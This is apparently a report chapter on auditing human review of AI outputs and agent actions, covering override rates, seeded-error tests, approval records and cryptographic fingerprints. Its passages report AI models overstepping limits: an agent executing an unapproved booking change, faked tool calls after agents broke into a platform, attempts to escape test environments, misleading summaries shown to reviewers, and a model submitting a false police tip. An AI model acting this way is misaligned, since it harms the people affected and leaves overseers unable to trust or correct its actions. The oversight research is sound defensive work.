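An edit is evidence that someone using the account dealt with that passage, unless the software made the change itself. How much more it shows depends on the edit. Guo and colleagues' coding scheme for the Irvine notes includes these examples:

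| Edit | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "one pump" becomes "500 mg" | The clinician noticed a wrong dose and knew or looked up the right one | Whether the other doses were right |
| "due to" becomes "likely due to" | The clinician considered how strong the evidence was | Whether the diagnosis was right |
| "lives with spouse" added | The clinician knew something the draft lacked | Whether the clinician read the text around it |
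| "right arm" becomes "R arm" | The clinician read the phrase, or has a habit of abbreviating | Whether it was the right arm |

An edit to one line of a draft doesn't show that the clinician checked the next line. Several physicians in Biro's test edited a message but left its error in place. Edits throughout a letter are better evidence of a full reading than edits clustered in the first paragraph, but the clinician may still have been tidying the prose without comparing any of it with the prescription.

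The unchanged passages may still have been checked, since a reviewer who checks a correct drug name has nothing to edit. To credit the consultant with that check, the investigator would need other evidence of it, such as a log showing that the consultant clicked on the source sentence or opened the medication list shortly before signing.

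## How can an auditor test whether reviews were real?

Suppose a hospital's log shows that a reviewer approved 996 AI outputs in a year and overrode four. If the AI made only four mistakes, the reviewer may have caught them all, but if it made 50, the reviewer missed at least 46. The log would look the same either way, so an auditor needs something to compare it with. The auditor can measure how often the AI is wrong, plant a known number of mistakes, or have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer.

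### Comparing overrides with the AI's error rate

The auditor draws a random sample of AI outputs as they stood before review. A second reviewer checks each one against its sources without knowing what the first reviewer decided. If the second reviewer checks 200 of 1,000 outputs and finds errors in 10, or 5%, the full set would contain about 50 errors. A first reviewer who overrode only four of the 1,000 outputs would have caught at most about 8% of those errors, and fewer if some of the overrides replaced correct outputs.

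With a sample of 200, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%, so the 1,000 outputs could contain from 24 to 90 errors. Even if there were only 24, four overrides would have caught at most 17% of them. But if the reviewer had made 30 overrides, the same sample couldn't distinguish a reviewer who caught every error from one who caught at most a third.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends this comparison and argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That claim is too strong when the person has reviewed only a few outputs. At an error rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 outputs contain no errors. For 200 outputs the chance is below one in 25,000, so a reviewer with no overrides has almost certainly let errors through. Even then, the reviewer may have read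 every output and wrongly trusted the faulty ones.

The error rate has to be calculated from the outputs that this reviewer received. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose the software sends its least certain outputs to a senior doctor, and 15% of those are wrong. If the doctor overrides 50 of 1,000, they caught at most a third of the 150 errors, whereas the hospital-wide error rate of 5% would suggest that they could have caught them all.

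The second reviewer will miss some errors too, so the first did worse than calculated. An AI checker would be cheaper, but in the audit of commercial scribes, one family of models flagged twice as many notes as another. The auditor should also exclude errors that nobody could have spotted from the material on the screen.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking individual defects instead. For each AI output, a company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, what defects the output contained and when someone discovered them. An auditor could then calculate what share of the known defects reviewers caught. This share overstates how well reviewers perform if many defects are never discovered, because a wrong drug name that nobody notices, for example, isn't counted.

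Real errors may also be too rare to measure detection well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about testing AI graders in which a sample of 100 items contains only two defects. Missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

### Planting errors and withdrawing them

Seeded errors give the auditor more mistakes to count. For the consultant's letters, a test could work like this:

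1. The auditor changes a drug name in a real draft and stores both versions in a register that the consultant cannot open.
2. The software delivers the altered draft to the usual inbox without marking it as a test. It blocks anyone from sending the draft or copying it into the patient's record.
3. The consultant corrects, rejects or signs the draft, and the software adds the response to the register.
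4. The software reveals the test, withdraws the altered draft and presents the original for a normal review.
5. The auditor confirms that no copy of the altered draft has left the system.

The hospital should try the block on simulated patients first, because the test could poison a real patient if the block failed. Using letters about invented patients for the whole test would be safer, but a consultant would notice a letter about someone they had never met. Such letters would suit reviewers who don't know the patients, such as staff who file incoming documents.

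Airports have long run tests of this kind. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer screening the bag reports it. The European Union's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015), as originally adopted, forbids showing screeners any sign of a test until a message appears afterwards. Screeners must log in with a unique identifier, and only authorised people may change the settings. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

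*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) studies an airport where a screener who spots a fictitious item has to examine the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. Similarly, when a reviewer catches an error planted in a letter, the original draft still needs its own review because it could contain a real error.

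Medicine has a precedent too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. That range is too wide to judge one person, because a reviewer with a long-run catch rate of either 40% or 80% could get this score.

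Buser and colleagues measured the same problem using nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. They cite a minimum reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first indication, and 0.8 for scores that have consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining.

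| Reliability | Images per screener, first six months | Images per screener, last six months | Average over all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The numbers rose because screeners' scores rose and became more alike, which made the screeners harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

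Reliability closely followed the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A reliability of 0.7 took 125 images on average, so a test with 20 images has *k* = 20/125 = 0.16 and a reliability of about 0.27. Nearly three quarters of the variation between its scores would be due to chance.

The airport inserted fictitious items into 2.9% of images. At that rate, a consultant who signs 20 drafts a day would need about 370 working days, or 7,400 drafts, to reach the 214 seeded errors needed. A hospital could seed errors more often, but its consultants would lose time and see errors at an unusually high rate.

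A department is much easier to measure than an individual clinician. If 100 clinicians each received five seeded errors and caught 60% overall, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 64%, or somewhat wider because each person's results tend to be similar. The hospital could then learn whether its review process works, but not which clinicians are careless.

### Do seeded errors predict real performance?

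Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on the seeded tests with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score raised the odds of finding the smuggled item by nearly half. The scores were therefore relevant to detecting real items, but the study covered only one airport, and an earlier study had found a correlation in one set of data but not in another.

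Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items and did better on the fictitious ones. One likely reason is that some of the images looked fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from one airport. They considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 8% for threats inside bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray.

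An auditor can look for the same gap in AI review by comparing the share of seeded errors a reviewer misses with the share of the AI's own errors they miss. Ghanem proposes dividing the second share by the first. If one reviewer caught 12 of 20 seeded errors (missing 40%) and at most four of 50 real errors (missing at least 92%), the ratio would be at least 2.3. That would mean either that the seeded errors were too easy or that the reviewer tends to overlook the kinds of mistake the AI makes. Ghanem has no field data on the ratio, and it would be imprecise with only 20 seeded errors.

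Hospitals could make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes the AI has made in the past, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems searched ten psychology papers for 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, and together the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Because the reviewers were machines, these figures don't measure how well clinicians catch errors, but a test containing only misspelled drug names could miss a similar weakness in clinicians. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system that flagged every sentence would have had a perfect score. A fair test therefore also needs drafts that the auditor knows to be correct.

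### Seeded tests of people who review AI

There is little evidence from real workplaces. Biro's test used a simulated inbox, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most empirical research on oversight uses controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

AI companies have the same gap. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report that Apollo has planted failures in the records of AI agents to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of November 2026, they knew of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose that companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest planting bad proposals from AI agents and counting how many the responsible humans override.

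A combined figure could look good because of the monitor even if human review was poor, so the log should show which stage missed each flaw. There would also be few tests. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Adding two planted ones a week would produce about 100 results a year, enough to roughly estimate the team's performance but not each member's.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's answer

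An auditor can learn more about a reviewer's independence if the software asks for their judgement first. The reviewer sees the source material and enters an answer, which the software locks and timestamps. It then reveals the AI's answer, and the reviewer makes a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the first judgement and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

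| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Reviewer keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Reviewer switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Reviewer switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Reviewer keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

In the mammogram experiment, a record of each radiologist's rating before they saw the AI's suggestion would have shown who abandoned a correct rating because of a wrong suggestion. If a reviewer's first judgement matches the AI's answer, an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI for the final decision. That matters less for an audit of oversight, because the record still shows that the reviewer gave the same answer before seeing the AI's. But a match proves little if the correct answer is nearly always the same. If 95% of cases should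 be approved, a reviewer who enters "approve" every time without reading anything will agree with an accurate AI about 95% of the time.

A consultant could enter the drug and dose before seeing the scribe's draft, though it wouldn't be sensible to write the whole letter first. If the draft named a different drug, the software could show the conflict before the consultant signed.

Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on a machine less often when they had to form their own judgement first. Other designs that make people think for themselves have had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people AI answers to 122 difficult items raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not change it significantly where the AI was wrong. The paper interprets this as over-reliance,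 although wrong answers would be expected to help less than right ones anyway. When people answered parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers, accuracy showed no such difference between items the AI got right and wrong.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a fact-checking process that took people through the AI's reasoning step by step. The process reduced over-reliance somewhat, but it also made people less confident and less willing to use the AI's final advice, which could lead them to reject good advice. The extra task of annotating the supporting documents may have been mentally demanding.

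The extra time depends on how much the reviewer has to enter. If entering the drug and dose takes ten seconds per letter, a clinic with 40 letters needs almost seven more minutes. Asking for them in a random tenth of letters would take 40 seconds but protect only those letters. Reviewers might also check those letters more carefully than the rest. The hospital could find out how much the order matters by comparing the errors that slip through in the two groups.

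### Objections to these tests

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect one, so the auditor should assume that the catch rate for seeded errors probably overstates real detection, and should keep changing the errors. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and the researchers recommend replacing more of the easy ones when average scores approach 90%. The organisation under audit may also be tempted to choose easy errors. British airports use a government-approved library of fictitious threats, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*, and a regulator could approve a similar library of errors for AI review.

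Staff can also inflate review times by leaving drafts open. This doesn't raise the catch rate, so an auditor who finds long review times and few caught errors has reason to distrust the times. It would also help not to set a target for review time. Override targets are just as easy to meet, because a reviewer can reject a few harmless drafts each week.

A high override rate is not evidence of good oversight either, since people often make a decision worse by overriding an algorithm, as Green found. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

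| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Correct outputs overridden | 20 of 950 (2%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| Errors left, if every needless override creates one | 30 | 230 |

Without any review, there would have been 50 errors. Reviewer B overrides more than three times as often but does no better than someone who picks outputs at random. An auditor therefore needs to know which outputs each reviewer overrode and whether those outputs were wrong.

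A pattern across a group of reviewers can't prove that a particular reviewer was careless. Imagine 100 equally good reviewers who each catch 60% of errors on average. If each received 20 seeded errors, about six of them would catch eight or fewer by chance. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorers would be punishing people who are no worse than their colleagues. A low score is a reason to run more tests and look at the person's working conditions. It also can't establish what someone did with a particular letter, because a reviewer who misses most errors may have read that one carefully. Closer monitoring of individuals also reduces their privacy.

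### What the log needs for each test

A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reviewer's working conditions, because they affect it. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes an airport study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more fictitious threats after ten minutes. Their hit rate first fell by 2%, then declined faster as the shift went on. If a doctor catches most seeded errors in the morning and few at the end of a long clinic, shorter sessions may help more than training.

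The reviewer's reasons are useful too. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends logging what reviewers took into account and any challenge or override. It also suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful.

| Test | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Overrides against error rate | The AI's original output, the reviewer's decision and the final version; why the software sent the item to this reviewer; the result of the independent check; when anyone found each error |
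| Seeded errors | The original and altered versions; the type and difficulty of the error; who received it and when; the response; proof of withdrawal; results for drafts known to be correct |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | The first judgement and its time; when the AI's answer first became visible on any screen; the final decision and the reasons for any change |
| All three | The reviewer's identity; the AI model's version; the length of the queue; the number of items already reviewed that shift; the time since the last break; the deadline |

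The software should save the queue length and workload with every decision, and log every screen that displays the AI's answer. If a consultant could read an AI scribe's draft on a phone before entering the drug name, a timestamp from the desktop software would not show that the consultant chose the drug before seeing the draft.

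## What should be recorded when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent's actions take effect as it works, whereas a scribe's draft has no effect until the consultant signs it. Suppose a consultant falls ill and a clinic asks an agent to move that day's 40 patients to other slots. For each patient, the agent reads the booking, checks the notes, looks for a free slot, changes the booking and sends a text. That makes 200 tool calls, and a nurse might approve all of them with one click. An investigator would later need to know which actions the click covered and whether the agent did what the nurse had approved.

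### Why agents need different records

The timing of an approval matters more with an agent than with a draft. The clinic can move a booking back in seconds, but it can't unsend a text. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checkpoint after a payment, a message or a change to a record comes too late for consent. It also warns that people who have to approve everything stop paying attention, so checkpoints belong before actions that are serious or hard to reverse.

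Public documents rarely explain where those checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources on agents, such as technical documentation. Of these 63 sources, 37 clearly showed traces of the agent's actions, but only six clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, and only four clearly showed an independent check of the result. The sample is not representative because they chose sources with plenty of technical detail. Companies may also have controls they don't describe.

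Agents also rely on standing permissions, which someone grants once and the agent uses many times. A manager might let the agent "rearrange clinic bookings" in March, and the agent might still be doing so in December, after the manager has left. Such permissions can cover more than the person who granted them realised. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, give the example of asking an agent to "investigate the failed deployment" of some software. The agent may use credentials and change configurations, even though the request sounds as if it only involves reading a few files.

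The log therefore needs to record the permission itself as well as the actions taken under it. Janssen says that checking whether an agent had valid authority means checking whether someone had granted it, whether anyone had revoked it, whether it covered this action, and whether it was in force at that moment. A reviewer can't check any of these from an entry that records only "permission used".

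Logging is also harder when agents hand work to other agents. The booking agent might pass the texts to a second agent run by another company, which might use a third to translate them. Sharma and Shah propose that each delegation carry an identifier linking it to the previous one, and that no agent be able to pass on more authority than it received. Without such identifiers, a log can contain every call and still not show which delegation each call belonged to.

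Even a complete log of permitted actions may not reveal a breach. In an example from Janssen, one agent reads confidential papers about a business deal and another sends messages to a trading desk, both within their permissions. A breach occurs if information from the papers ends up in a message, and an investigator can find that out only if the log links each message to the material used to write it. Those links would still not show that a person had read the papers on one screen and typed the contents into another.

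Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, concludes that agents scatter the decision and the evidence for it, and make it unclear who is responsible. The paper assesses whether different kinds of system can supply six properties of a good decision record. Systems that follow fixed rules supply five automatically, while agents supply none without extra machinery. Solozobov based these scores on the systems' designs rather than on logs from deployed systems, so an unusually well-built agent might do better.

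### The approval record, field by field

An approval record shows what a person was asked to approve, what they saw and what they decided. For one of the 40 patients, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for patient 23 |
|---|---|
| Action proposed | Move a wound check from 7 January at 10:00 to 12 January at 09:30, in the same clinic, and text the patient |
| What the nurse saw | One row in a list of 40, with both dates and the label "routine" |
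| Evidence | Available: booking, referral letter, last clinic note. Opened: booking |
| Identity and authority | The nurse's own login, with a role that allows rescheduling; the agent's separate identifier and version |
| Options offered | Approve, change or reject each row; approve all; refer to a doctor |
| Decision and reason | Approved, no reason given |
| Time | List displayed at 14:05, decision at 14:11 |
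| Scope and expiry | This move only, once, before 18:00 that day |
| Action executed | Added by the appointment system when it changes the booking |

The log must record the proposed action as the exact command, including its dates, places and recipients. A summary such as "Reschedule affected patients" would fit almost anything the agent then did.

The clinic needs to save a separate record of what the nurse saw, because a screen can leave out part of a command or show a misleading description of it. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by getting agents to show tired reviewers harmless-looking summaries. The record should include any boxes the software had already ticked and whether the nurse scrolled far enough to see row 23.

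The evidence field should record what it does for drafts, plus any explanation the agent gave for its choice. The nurse may have relied on that explanation, so the log should keep it as something the nurse read. An investigator shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of why the agent chose that slot, because Anthropic's researchers have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

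If the agent works through the nurse's login, its 200 actions look like the nurse's own, which is the problem of borrowed passwords on a larger scale. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends that agents use their own identity when acting on a user's behalf. Deployers can also fail to record the person at all. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) traced its AI workflows and recorded which client organisation was using the system, but not which individual was overseeing it.

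Authority is separate from identity. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for work done by agents, mainly in software development. The record must name an accountable owner, but naming a human reviewer is optional. In the paper's worked example, the owner and the reviewer have the same email address. That may be acceptable for a small code change, but an organisation that promises independent review would need the log to show two different people.

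The options matter because they limit what a decision can mean. If the nurse could only choose between "approve all" and "cancel", an approval might mean that the nurse thought 39 rows were fine and accepted the other, despite a doubt, so that they could go through. A choice for each row lets the nurse register a doubt about one patient without delaying the rest.

The reason can usually stay blank for a routine approval. A reason is more useful for rejections and changes, which are rarer and show the clinic what the agent gets wrong.

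An approval also needs an expiry time. At 14:11 the nurse judged the slots and the patients' conditions as they were then, and both could have changed by the next morning. The scope should specify whether the agent may use the approval once or repeatedly, and whether it may retry after a failed attempt.

The system that carried out the action should supply the last field, not the agent. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If the agent's transcript is the only record of what it did, an investigator can't easily detect faked calls.

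### Tying the approval to the action

Storing the proposed and executed actions lets an investigator compare them afterwards. Software can also check that they match before the action is executed, using a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and the same text always gives the same string. Changing one digit in a date produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one.

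For the clinic, the process could work like this:

1. The approval software writes the proposed move in a fixed format, with the patient, old slot, new slot, clinic and text message always in the same order.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of that text.
3. It shows the nurse the move and, if the nurse approves, stores the fingerprint with the approval.
4. When the agent tries to change the booking, a checkpoint in front of the appointment system calculates the fingerprint of the change that the agent has actually requested.
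5. If an unused, unexpired approval has the same fingerprint, the change goes through and the checkpoint marks the approval as used. Otherwise, it blocks the change and the agent has to ask again.

The fixed format prevents false alarms, because "12 January" and "12/01" mean the same date to a British nurse but have different fingerprints. Marking approvals as used stops the agent from repeating an approved action, which matters much more for a payment than for a booking.

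The checkpoint has to be somewhere the agent can't avoid or alter. Kainan and Hershman would put it on the platform that releases the finished work, outside the software that runs the agent, and would treat a missing record as a failure. If the booking agent also had a direct login to the appointment system, it could make changes without approval, and the fingerprints would never be used.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the approved and executed texts were the same. If the clinic's location was not in the text, the agent could send patient 23 to a different hospital without changing the fingerprint. If the location was in the text but not on the nurse's screen, the fingerprint would match even though the nurse didn't know about the change of site. The software should therefore build the screen and the fingerprint from the same fields. A match also doesn't show that the decision was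 good, because the fingerprints would match even if the nurse approved all 40 rows without reading them.

When nobody can list the exact actions in advance, a nurse could instead approve a rule, such as "any morning slot in the same clinic before 15 January". The approval would then hold the rule's fingerprint, and the checkpoint would test each move against the rule. This saves time and lets the agent respond when a slot fills up. But the log should record that the nurse reviewed a rule, not the 40 individual appointments.

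### Thirty-eight approvals and one wrong appointment

Suppose the clinic stores the fingerprints but has not installed the checkpoint that blocks mismatches. The nurse approves 38 of the 40 moves and rejects the ones for patients 17 and 31. The agent then reports moving 38 appointments. A manager who compared the totals would find nothing wrong.

The entries for patient 23 tell a different story. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened to four characters.

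| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Agent | Proposes a move to 12 January at 09:30; fingerprint 9c41 |
| 14:05 | Approval screen | Displays 12 January at 09:30 in row 23 |
| 14:11 | Approval screen | Nurse approves 9c41 |
| 14:19 | Appointment system | A receptionist books another patient into that slot |
| 14:20 | Agent | Finds the slot taken and selects 19 January at 09:30 |
| 14:20 | Appointment system | Moves patient 23 to 19 January at 09:30; fingerprint e07b |
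| 14:21 | Messaging system | Texts patient 23 the date of 19 January |

The investigator can find the problem without reading all 200 actions by comparing the list of approved fingerprints with the list of executed ones. Thirty-seven fingerprints are on both lists. Fingerprint 9c41 is only on the approved list, so the agent never carried out that move. Fingerprint e07b is only on the executed list, so the agent made a change nobody had approved. Neither of the two rejected moves is on the executed list, which confirms that the agent respected the rejections.

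The agent's choice was plausible, since it offered the same time a week later. But if the patient's stitches had to come out by 14 January, the nurse would probably have refused the later date. The patient is unlikely to complain, because the 19th is the only date they received.

The 14:05 entry protects the nurse because it records the display. Without it, the clinic would have an approval in the nurse's name and an appointment on the wrong date, and might conclude that the nurse had overlooked the error. The 14:19 entry shows how the mistake happened. It belongs to a receptionist who had nothing to do with the agent, so an investigator who requested only the agent's log would miss it.

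The records are less informative about the 37 moves that went as planned. The nurse had the list open for six minutes, an average of nine seconds per row. Rejecting the moves for patients 17 and 31 is fairly good evidence that the nurse considered those two, but the nurse could have checked the other rows carefully or not at all. Both patients still had appointments with a consultant who was ill, so a useful record would also name the person who took over their cases.

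With the checkpoint in place, the appointment system would have blocked the move at 14:20, and the nurse would have received a new request showing 19 January. The log would contain a blocked action and a second decision, and patient 23 might have had the stitches out on time.

### Actions that no person reviewed

Most of an agent's actions will never have an approval record, because nobody could examine 200 tool calls for every cancelled clinic. That can be a sensible arrangement. It becomes misleading when the software uses one field, such as "approved: yes", for everything it allowed to happen. An auditor needs to be able to separate these cases:

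| What happened | What the log should record |
|---|---|
| The nurse saw the move and approved it | Approval by a person, with the full approval record |
| A rule allows any move of less than seven days | Automatic approval; the rule, its author and its date |
| Another AI model checked the move and found no problem | Check by a model; its version, instructions and result |
| Nobody answered within ten minutes, so the agent went ahead | Timeout; action executed without review |
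| The nurse felt unable to decide and asked a doctor | Abstention; the person who received the question |
| The nurse looked at the move the next day | Review after execution |

Timeouts are the easiest to misread. If the software proceeds when nobody answers, silence has the same effect as consent, and dozens of "approvals" can accumulate on a busy afternoon while the nurse is with patients. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) point out in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* that an abstention may look the same as a timeout in current systems. Their protocol makes "I should not decide this" a separate event, which would show an investigator that someone thought about the question.

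Checks by AI models are becoming common, and they can work faster than people can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to escape its test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The human learns only about the cases the classifier flagged, and only after it has decided. An accurate log would record the classifier's decision and the person's response as separate events. It would show no human review of the actions the classifier let through, because there was none.

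When the agent looks up a free slot under the standing permission from March, the log should cite that permission and the manager who granted it. The nurse's name shouldn't appear just because the nurse was logged in. Kainan and Hershman's optional reviewer field creates a small ambiguity, because an empty field could mean either that nobody reviewed the work or that nobody filled it in. A compulsory field that accepts "none" would remove the ambiguity.

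### How often do people approve?

Developers' figures suggest that people approve nearly all of an agent's requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw. It also found that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

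As with overrides of drafts, nobody can interpret a 93% approval rate without knowing how many proposals were bad. The nurse's rate was 95%, and it would have been the same if the two rejections had been random. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, have told the US government's standards agency that users who see many prompts start to approve them without scrutiny. Interruptions may be better evidence of attention, because a user has to notice something before stepping in. But a user who turns off the prompts and never interrupts could be following closely or not watching at all.

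An approval rate also leaves out the actions that never produced a prompt. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions. Standing permissions cover 900 of them, and the user approves 93 of the remaining 100. The approval rate is 93%, but a person approved only 9.4% of the 993 actions that went ahead. A company could raise the approval rate to look careful by prompting for trivial actions, or reduce the number of prompts by widening the standing permissions. A report on oversight should therefore give the number of actions in each category as well as the rate.

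Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. If each engineer now has more code to approve, they may have less time for each change. Records of when each change was approved and how large it was could show whether this has happened.

### Comparing the proposals

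Several groups have proposed formats for these records, and they concentrate on different parts of the problem.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a schema that focuses on how people and AI divide the work. It would record when authority passes from one to the other, whether the system kept to its declared role, where the oversight checkpoints were, how people repaired misunderstandings, the grounds for an output, and who owned the final decision. At the clinic, these records would show whether the agent had quietly gone from suggesting slots to choosing them, which is roughly what happened with patient 23. The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.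 The examples show what the schema could capture, but they don't test whether a busy organisation would manage to fill it in.

CHAP focuses more on the moment when a person changes an agent's work. It stores the override as the exact difference between the two versions, with the person's reason, searchable tags and a fingerprint of the content. Its approvals can carry a digital signature. Shahid and colleagues at Brightbeam AI describe an agent that drafts a refund and a reviewer who changes the amount as a goodwill gesture. An ordinary ticketing system might keep only the final amount, so an auditor would not know that a person had changed it, or why. If the nurse had moved one patient to a different day instead of rejecting the row, CHAP would preserve both dates.

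Janssen's criterion, that a log needs labels and links between events, can be used to test other log formats. The clinic's log passes on whether the nurse approved a given move, because the fingerprint connects the approval to the execution. If the same entries weren't connected, an investigator would have to match 38 approvals to 38 changes by hand and guess what to do with the one that didn't match. Janssen predicts that adding more entries without labels and links will help less and less.

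Tracing is a more general approach. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that engineers use to follow a request through many pieces of software, represents the work as a tree of "spans", each a step with a start, an end and some details. In the clinic, the span for the whole job would contain a span for each patient, which would in turn contain one for each tool call. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product that builds on this standard, adds fingerprints to the records and logs a reviewer's decision and comments. The tree shows the order of events clearly, such as the slot filling up at 14:19 and the agent choosing another at 14:20, provided that the appointment system contributes to the same trace. But the usual fields for AI cover things like prompts and word counts, so the deployer has to add what the nurse saw and was allowed to do.

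Governments have said more about when AI agents need human approval than about what they should record. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI calls for human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the framework also requires traceability and auditability, and that no regulation prescribes a particular design for agents' permissions. Under the framework, the clinic would probably need approval to send the texts, which it can't take back, but perhaps not to search the diary.

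| Proposal | Main contribution to the record | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction-trace schema | Shifts of authority and ownership of the decision | One invented workflow and one legal case |
| CHAP | What a person changed, and why | Draft version 0.2; two implementations pass the same software tests |
| Janssen's criterion | Labels and links between events | Logical argument; experiment planned |
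| Kainan and Hershman's signed record | A link between the agent's sessions and the result | Design only |
| Sharma and Shah's architecture | A chain of delegated authority | Specification, with partial software |
| OpenTelemetry-based tracing | The order and timing of every step | In everyday use for software; Traccia's case rests on its architecture |
| Singapore's framework | When to require approval | Government guidance |

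CHAP's two implementations, written in different programming languages, handled the same test messages correctly, which suggests that two hospitals could exchange records. The tests didn't involve a nurse, an investigator or a disputed decision, so the results are easy to overestimate. Shahid and colleagues consider the protocol ready for experiments and early pilots, but advise anyone who needs stability to wait for version 1.0.

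Tracing has the strongest practical record. *Engaged AI Governance* describes a company whose team could inspect the calls to its language models and diagnose errors that customers had reported. According to a quotation in the paper, the new system let them "trace exactly what happened". But the traces covered the software and did not name the overseer, and an investigation into human oversight would need that name.

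The most relevant test would be Janssen's planned comparison of how well experts do with different logs. Under the plan, the criterion is wrong or trivial if experts do as well with a bare log as with a labelled and linked one. Even after a good result, seeded errors would still be needed because, as Solozobov notes, trace data alone isn't enough to tell a real override from a ceremonial one.

Ordinary tracing plus an approval record with a fingerprint looks like the most practical option for a clinic that has to choose now. It uses existing tools and would have caught the wrong appointment. The ICML schema and CHAP are useful for checking what such a record might leave out.

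### A complete log that nobody had read

All these proposals improve what an organisation stores, but an incident at Anthropic shows that records help little until someone reviews them. The Fortune article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the company was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips.

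The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the model's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." In effect, the model had standing permission to do something that whoever wrote the instructions had not imagined.

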